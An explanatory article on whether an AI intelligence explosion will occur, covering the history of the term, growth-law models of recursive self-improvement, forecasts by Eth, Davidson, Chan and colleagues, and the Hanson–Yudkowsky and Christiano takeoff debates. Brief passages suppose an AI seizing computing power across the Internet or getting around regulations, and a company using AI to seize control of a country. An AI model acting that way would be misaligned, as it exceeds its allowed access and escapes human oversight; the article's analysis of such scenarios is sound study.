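# Whether an intelligence explosion will occur, and what shape and timing it might have

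## What "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway process in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, the improved systems do it faster, and progress that would have taken years takes months. "Singularity" is an older and looser word. Some writers use it to mean a turning point in history, and others a period of very fast technological change. In mathematics, it can mean a point at which some quantity in an equation becomes infinite. People who study the subject disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, how fast it would go and when it might begin, partly because they use the same word for different things.

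### Where the words come from

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary by the mathematician Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and a pioneer of computing, about technology that was speeding up so much that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam did not record which of them had used the word, though later authors credit von Neumann.

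Von Neumann came closer to the modern idea in his work on automata, which he began in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes a passage in which he supposed that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build successors more capable than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive".

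The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

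*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) connected the two terms. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, read von Neumann's remark as a comment on ordinary technical progress, but thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He argued that existing models of the world would stop working after the singularity. He thought it could come about through AI, computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

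In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) broadened the term again, to mean a future period in which technology changes so rapidly that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence was exponential trends across many technologies. He added that growth rates in that period would remain finite, so this best-known version of the singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

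"Recursive self-improvement" is the newest of the terms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity, and plausibly its origin, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who used it in 2001 and 2008.

### Five ideas that often run together

Suppose a laboratory's AI writes half of its code. The implications depend first on what the code is for. If it runs the company's website and billing, better AI may still bring in more customers, whose money buys chips to train a better AI. This is a *feedback loop*, because the system's output becomes an input, but the AI is doing no AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably belong to some loop of this kind, and that AI has for a long time.

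If the code is the software that trains the laboratory's next model, an AI system is helping to build a more capable one, which will help to build the one after that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this *recursive self-improvement*, using the term inclusively to cover cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Others use a much stricter definition. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that it is "not there yet". OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). The two companies may agree on the facts and differ only in how they define the term. The inclusive sense is more useful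 because it leaves open whether progress keeps accelerating.

The laboratory is still far from *full automation* of AI research. Its staff still write half the code, choose the experiments and judge the results. If coding takes 40 per cent of the time in a typical project, an AI that instantly writes half the code saves 20 per cent of the time, making the project 1.25 times as fast. An AI that instantly wrote all the code would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. There is a similar gap between code and research at Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, and it still finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to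 pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a usable test for full automation, which is whether AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers at the same cost. They call this automatability rather than automation because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that an AI could already do.

Passing the test would not guarantee *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. Suppose the laboratory automates all its research. Each time its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But ideas get harder to find, so suppose each doubling also takes three times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes 13.5, so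 progress slows down even though the research is fully automated. If each doubling took only 1.5 times as much work as the one before, they would take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months. Full automation is also not necessary, since a strong enough loop could accelerate with a fixed human staff still in it. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation and concluded that the loop was then too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger.

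A *finite-time singularity* is a stronger condition still, and it is a property of mathematical models. In the accelerating version of the laboratory, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so any finite number of doublings takes less than 24 months in total, and efficiency passes every finite level before then. In an actual laboratory, a training run takes some minimum time. If no doubling could take less than a month, progress would accelerate until it reached one doubling a month and then continue at that rate, without a singularity.

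In its ordinary, loose sense, "intelligence explosion" means any acceleration large enough to fit years of progress into months. Cunningham and colleagues use a strict sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. When a writer confidently denies that an intelligence explosion is possible, it helps to check which sense they mean.

### Where AI progress comes from

Developers get more capable models by using more computing power, better algorithms and more or better data. Growth in computing power, or compute, is the most clearly documented of these. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Besides training finished models, laboratories need experimental compute, for trying out research ideas, and inference compute, for running models, including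 those that work as researchers. By another Epoch AI estimate, final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

Algorithms are the recipes developers use to turn compute and data into a model. The standard measure of their quality is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By 2026, better algorithms had made it possible to match its accuracy at predicting text with 1/700 of the training time, an improvement of roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect range from 3 times a year for pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model.

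The estimates vary widely partly because researchers do not observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually estimate how much a model should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the remainder to algorithms, much as economists attribute to technology the growth that labour and capital do not explain. The remainder also depends on scale. One study in the review found pretraining gains of 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones, a difference that a single figure for algorithmic progress would hide.

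Researchers use "effective compute" to mean the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory trains a model with four times the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the result is about what twelve times the compute would have given with the old algorithms.

Data means the text, worked examples and practice tasks from which a model learns. It is the hardest of these inputs to track because laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. It also overlaps with algorithms, since better filtering of training text shows up in the statistics as algorithmic progress. At least one researcher argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

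AI can improve some of these inputs much faster than others. Adding chips requires factories, electricity and a lot of money, while a better algorithm requires an idea and some experiments, and a laboratory can run it on chips it already owns. A *software intelligence explosion* would be one driven by better algorithms alone, with the number of chips held constant.

### The basic growth law

Economists use *elasticity* to measure how strongly an output depends on an input. It is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

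Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation with one elasticity in it. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, or for some other measure of AI capability. Then

dA/dt = k × Aᵖ

The left side is the rate at which A changes over time, k is a constant that sets the speed, and p is the elasticity of that rate with respect to A. When A rises by one per cent, the rate rises by about p per cent. In models of automated research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises p, while duplicated effort and the growing scarcity of easy ideas lower it.

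With p below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord notes that A grows in a straight line if p = 0 and with the square of time if p = ½. With p equal to 1, every doubling takes equally long, so growth is exponential, like compound interest. Economists call this case a knife-edge because the slightest change in p makes growth slower or faster than exponential. With p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A follows a hyperbola that rises towards infinity at a definite date, which is the finite-time singularity.

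A short calculation shows that, in all three cases, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1 − p) times as long as the one before. At p = 2 the factor is one half, which matches a toy model that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who wrote about the subject in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and the whole infinite series would be complete at the end of year four.

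The threshold at p = 1 is also the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration as Cunningham and colleagues define it. If p is fixed, crossing the threshold always leads to a singularity in this equation, though other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without one. But p can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to fall if AI improves some parts of model-building and leaves others as bottlenecks, in which case an acceleration could be temporary.

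Modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before the date of the vertical line, much as physicists take a singularity in their equations as a sign that some effect they left out must take over. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Modellers who use a hyperbolic curve are claiming only that it fits better than an exponential for some period, which may be short but cover a large range of capability.

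In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind, with p close to 2, to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post on the model, the actual population stopped following the curve around the year 2000. The equation described many centuries of growth well but did not predict how that growth would end.

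### Three positions and what divides them

Most views about an intelligence explosion fall into three groups, which the growth law helps to distinguish. People who expect a fast explosion driven by software think that p will exceed 1 once AI can do the research itself, even if the stock of chips stays constant. They think *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, could be over within months or a few years.

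A second group doubts that software improvements alone can cause runaway progress but sees a wider feedback loop. More capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for chips and data that make AI more capable still. This loop could also accelerate, but more slowly, because factories and power stations take years to build.

The remaining group expects no explosion. Some think new ideas will get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. Others think the loop will run short of something AI cannot supply, or that political resistance will stop it. Anthropic considers a similar stall possible but unlikely.

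The most basic disagreement is over returns to research, meaning how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Even favourable returns might not be enough for an intelligence explosion if progress also needs experimental compute and data that do not grow along with the number of AI researchers. People also interpret the present evidence differently. A surge in AI-written code could be the start of a general acceleration, or it could show that *narrow capabilities* (skill at well-specified, easily checked tasks) are improving faster than the *broad capabilities* that matter across the economy. Those who expect an acceleration disagree about how steep it would be and what would end it. Forecasts of when it might begin vary so widely largely because each depends on answers to all these questions.

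## The case that automated AI research will bring a fast explosion

People who expect a fast explosion point out that AI research is a job done by a few thousand people at the leading companies, mostly at a keyboard. If AI learns to do that job, a company can copy it onto every chip it owns, and the copies' discoveries will make the next copies better at the work. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." Robotics and the other sciences can come later, because he expects the much more capable AI that results to transform them within years.

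### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

Set out step by step, the argument that Good made in 1965 runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, and machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

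Step 1 is a definition, and steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 4 follows only if each improvement makes the next at least as easy to reach, a premise Good did not state.

The premise fails in the earlier example of a laboratory where each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. The AI there keeps getting better at research, but the research gets harder even faster. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow.

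An explosion in the loose sense requires the premise to hold only until the machines are far more capable than people. Most current defenders of a fast explosion hold this weaker version of the premise.

### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Predicting that the move from AI to AI++ will take only a year or two is therefore a much stronger claim than his.

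Chalmers supported the claim that AI will arrive by pointing out that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Whether AI then leads to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot get a superhuman child by trying harder. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, and he expected the first AI to come from an extendible method. Machine learning fits this description well, since developers have for years made models more capable by adding computing power and data and refining the algorithms.

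The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This states Good's hidden premise more exactly. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, then 25 generations multiply intelligence about elevenfold. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never gets much above 21 per cent.

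Chalmers thought the true returns might well be better than proportionate. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing helped invent the computer and the average person did not. The example is suggestive, but it shows only that small differences in ability can matter a lot at one moment in a field's history. It does not show how quickly problems get harder as designers move far beyond the human range, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised both Chalmers and Bostrom on this point.

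Each step of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers named disasters (a war might destroy the laboratories), disinclination (people or the machines themselves might not want to continue) and active prevention (governments might forbid the work). A treaty that halted AI research would therefore prevent the explosion without refuting Chalmers.

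### What thinking earns when it is reinvested

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the hidden premise as a question about investment. A mind, or a group of minds, can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more. Yudkowsky called the yield on this investment "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The entry *Intelligence explosion* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the same idea to define an explosion as what happens if a machine gets fast, consistent returns on improving its own cognitive powers over an extended period. The usual example is a machine that rewrites its own software, but the definition also covers one that seizes computing power across the Internet.

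Yudkowsky looked for evidence about these returns in human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. His most interesting argument came from evolution. Natural selection is a blind process that did not become cleverer as brains improved, yet it kept finding worthwhile improvements all the way from our ape-like ancestors to modern humans. If a process of roughly constant ability could keep making progress over that period, a designer whose ability grew with each success should have sped up.

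Chip-making is a more ambiguous case. Chips doubled in power every couple of years while engineers' brains stayed the same, so faster-thinking engineers might have made the doublings come faster. But the industry also hired far more engineers and spent far more money to keep up that pace, so part of the progress came from a growing workforce. Yudkowsky, who did not claim to have settled the matter, proposed that each side write down the curves of returns it believed in and check which were inconsistent with the historical record. Later attempts to measure the returns to AI research are close to what he asked for.

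In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of progress takes. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's term for the point at which the system starts to supply most of it is the "crossover".

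If, past the crossover, optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance scales as intelligence to the power s, Bostrom's equation becomes the basic growth law with p = 1 − s. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A system that had just learned to read well could absorb the world's libraries, and its owners could buy it many more computers. He also thought people overestimate the distance between a dull person and a genius because they rarely compare either with a mouse. He concluded that a takeoff, whenever it came, would probably be explosive. The argument about reading is weaker now, because developers train models on much of the world's text before the models are as capable as human researchers.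 AI will therefore have largely made that gain before it takes over the research. Recalcitrance is also defined as whatever effort progress turns out to need, so the equation can't be used to predict anything until somebody measures it.

### An explosion without new chips

Sceptics of these arguments often object that better chips take time to make. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed this objection in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, by asking whether a software intelligence explosion could follow if the stock of chips stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research.

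They begin with human researchers' current pace. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and just under four for running them. They think new abilities have contributed even more to progress than efficiency has, although these are harder to measure.

AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Once AI can handle 95 per cent of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5 per cent, which then get 20 times as much of their time as before. After full automation, the number of researchers depends on how many copies of the AI the chips can run.

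That number is large because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. As a rule of thumb, training on a token (a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word on average) takes about three times as much computation as producing one. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. If it then uses the same chips to run the model, with each copy writing about ten words a second, it can run roughly 400,000 copies, whatever the model's size. Eth and Davidson likewise put the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years because developers were training larger models on more data.

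The copies would have advantages over human colleagues. They could work around the clock. A copy that had drawn up a research plan could duplicate itself to carry it out, so every member of the team would understand the plan perfectly. A company could also run the copies faster on the tasks that mattered most. Eth and Davidson guess that this workforce would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two.

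This jump happens once, when machines replace a much smaller human workforce, and it could be a brief explosion in the loose sense even if progress slowed afterwards. The claim that acceleration would sustain itself is separate. Eth and Davidson argue from historical data that returns to software research have probably been high enough for that to happen.

They also calculate the effect of lower returns. If the first doubling after automation took a month and each later one took 35 per cent longer than the last, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to the present pace of AI progress from all sources, including new chips. So once AI can do research, even a slowing feedback loop could keep it improving at something like today's rate for a year with a fixed number of chips.

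### How a fixed stock of chips becomes a growing workforce

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million automated researchers, and the paper allows for a range from 2 million to 200 million.

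The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ones could need thousands of seconds of machine thinking to match one second of a human expert's. If a day's research took 2 billion tokens, 4,000 times the test figure, the same chips would support only 5,000 AI researchers, about as many as the human staff they would replace.

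Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves either the tokens needed for a day's research or the cost of each token, and so doubles the workforce. In the table, the first doubling takes six months. The last three columns show the months elapsed if each doubling takes 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much work as the one before.

| Efficiency doublings | Tokens for a day's research | AI researchers on the same chips | Months, 1.5 times the work | Months, 2 times the work | Months, 3 times the work |
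|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 billion | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 500 million | 20,000 | 10.5 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 250 million | 40,000 | 14 | 18 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 62.5 million | 160,000 | 18 | 30 | 79 |
| 10 | 2 million | 5.1 million | 23 | 60 | 680 |

With no new chips, the workforce grows from 5,000 to about 5 million in all three cases. This takes less than two years if each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, five years if it needs twice as much, and 57 years if it needs three times as much.

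The example makes some important simplifications. It assumes that the researchers get a constant share of the chips, that they have enough computing power left for experiments, and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some would duplicate each other's work. Eth and Davidson also make this last assumption, and note that a more realistic model would bring the fast and slow cases closer to the steady one. On the other hand, the example counts only the number of researchers. A company could also use better algorithms to train more capable ones, and a great many mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would.

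Improvement of this kind must eventually stop, because there is a limit to how good an algorithm a fixed set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above the human level. They argue that humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. They also estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers used close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models in 2025. If the brain estimate is roughly right, training could become at least a hundred times as efficient.

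Eth and Davidson take seriously two obstacles, the computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train each new generation of AI. They suggest that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early and use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. These workarounds are plausible, but nobody has tried them at this scale, and Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of the returns to research because the hardware is fixed. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at between 30 and 60 per cent, assuming that AI can do all AI research, that the stock of chips stays constant and that people do not intervene. Eth and Davidson think some kind of intelligence explosion is more likely than that, because companies would in reality keep adding chips.

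### What Chan and colleagues claim

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper attracted attention partly because of its 22 authors, who include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper develops their argument and is not an independent check on it.

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 53 per cent of machine-learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 per cent likely (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*). The survey defined it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years.

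Chan and colleagues are most confident about automation. They write that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They expect this work to be automated before most other jobs because it is largely digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have both a strong commercial motive and unmatched data on their own work. Clark had already gone further in his own *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), where he put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He was forecasting automation, and whether an explosion followed would depend on what happened afterwards.

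Chan and colleagues are more cautious about the explosion itself. They write that preliminary evidence suggests automation could trigger one, and that there is "a coherent pathway" consistent with what researchers know, but they do not give a probability. They also say that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

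Their simplest argument imagines less research labour instead of more. If the leading companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so it would be odd if a vast increase in research labour made little difference. This is a good argument against the view that researchers hardly matter, but it does not rule out steeply diminishing returns. Even if losing most researchers would slow progress dramatically, adding many more might help little because other resources could run short.

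The paper also explains why this feedback loop might behave differently from earlier ones. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but this did not cause runaway progress because people still did much of the work and factories took years to build. As AI takes over more of its own development, each software advance speeds up more of the next round, and a company can use the improved system almost at once.

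To estimate the size of the effect, they use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves. After full automation, they assume that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. The equation then becomes the basic growth law with p = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. They average past estimates for three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p equal to 1.39.

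With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about a year and a half. At that point, a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Leaving out limits on computing power and data makes the calculation optimistic, but it is also conservative because it starts from today's pace and ignores any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work.

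The value of λ is somewhat suspect. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts. In this model, the returns to research, r = λ/β, determine whether progress accelerates, but how quickly the acceleration builds depends on the difference between the two exponents. If both were half as large, r would be unchanged and progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold increase would take about 32 months instead of 17.

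The paper argues from limited data that diminishing returns probably would not stop the loop. The evidence on computing power is mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. A shortage of data seems less serious for AI research, where an AI can test a change and quickly see the result, than for biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. For tasks that are hard to automate, the paper has only a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. It has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

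They also leave the consequences open. AI could become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it became superhuman in general, which would give societies more time to respond. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much if it had to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

The companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on how much research AI is doing and how fast algorithms are improving. They say that to estimate the returns to research properly, outsiders would also need to know how each company divides its research spending between human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.

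## The case for a gradual acceleration through chips, factories and the wider economy

Besides improving algorithms, AI could design faster chips, run the factories that make them and earn the money that pays for both. People who expect a gradual acceleration think these slower kinds of improvement will matter at least as much as better software, so progress will speed up over years or decades and involve many companies and countries. "Gradual" is relative here, since some of them expect the world economy to eventually double every few months.

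### One system racing ahead, or many trading improvements

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, a burst nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people inventing technologies over decades or centuries and building on each other's work.

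Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It chooses a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was among the few who understood so early what computers could do, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community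 of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or rivals who can't see and copy each other's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. An AI that improved its own design would be improving the engineer, whereas Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged.

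*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a later version of Hanson's case. In it, Hanson argued that over 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that algorithmic progress seemed to follow hardware progress. He compared brains to cities and ecosystems, which work well because they have many capable parts. He told AI Impacts that he could change his mind if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

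Modern AI gives both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. One general training method has produced systems that can do a very wide range of tasks, and Yudkowsky has since written that this happened faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. But building these systems took enormous numbers of chips and thousands of researchers at competing companies, not a small team with a secret design. The debate also combined two questions, how fast AI would accelerate and whether one project would take over. These can have different answers, since an industry whose members copy each other's improvements could accelerate very quickly without any one of them taking over.

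### Christiano's four-year test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow rather than fast if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent recently, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

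Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and it would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky disputed that the worse version would have such a large effect, because chimpanzees have brains very like ours but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it at every stage, so sudden jumps in usefulness are less likely. This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky can still reply that a small change in design once produced many abilities together, and might do so again.

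AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to history, looking for any time when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution counted as slow. The figures come from estimates collected on Wikipedia, and the earliest are very uncertain, so the ancient exceptions may not be real.

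Output can also be a misleading measure of AI progress, as the blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at a thousandth of the total and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by about 4 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third, then more than fivefold in the fourth. Because output doubles within a single year without first taking four years to double, this takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test, even though the AI-driven part grew at the same rate throughout.

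Yudkowsky also expects output to be misleading, but because rules hold it back. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. World output might therefore stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

Even a continuous takeoff could be quick. In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to the blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

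### Software, chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI can drive further AI progress. In the *software loop*, which drives the fast explosion described in the previous section, AI improves the algorithms and data used to produce the next AI. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though developers can improve an already trained model much faster.

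In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips can train more capable models and run more AI researchers, who in turn design better chips. This work is harder to automate than software because specialists learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and must test their ideas in physical experiments. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but at recent rates they would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist.

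The *chip production loop* increases the number of chips. Robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, and the extra chips help to produce AI that can design better robots. This is the slowest loop, because a new chip factory takes years to build, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider it the most likely to sustain an acceleration. If doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build new ones, growth is already exponential, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, although innovation has historically more than compensated for scarcity.

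They expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production, and the earlier loops to continue when the later ones start. An explosion could therefore need software alone, or software and chip technology (an "AI-technology" explosion), or all three loops (a "full-stack" explosion). Their estimates for each are:

| Type of explosion | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute | Who would hold power |
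|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model (months) | About 50% | About 10¹² times | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| AI-technology | Printing a new stock of chips (many months) | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times | The same owners, with some influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Building factories (years) | About 90% | About 10²³ times | A wide range of industries and countries, including China and the Gulf states |

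In a large software explosion, one company could pull so far ahead that its leaders could use AI to seize control of a country. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely because it depends on mines, power stations and builders as well as laboratories. But it could favour authoritarian governments, which may find it easier to clear land for factories quickly and to invest a large share of national income.

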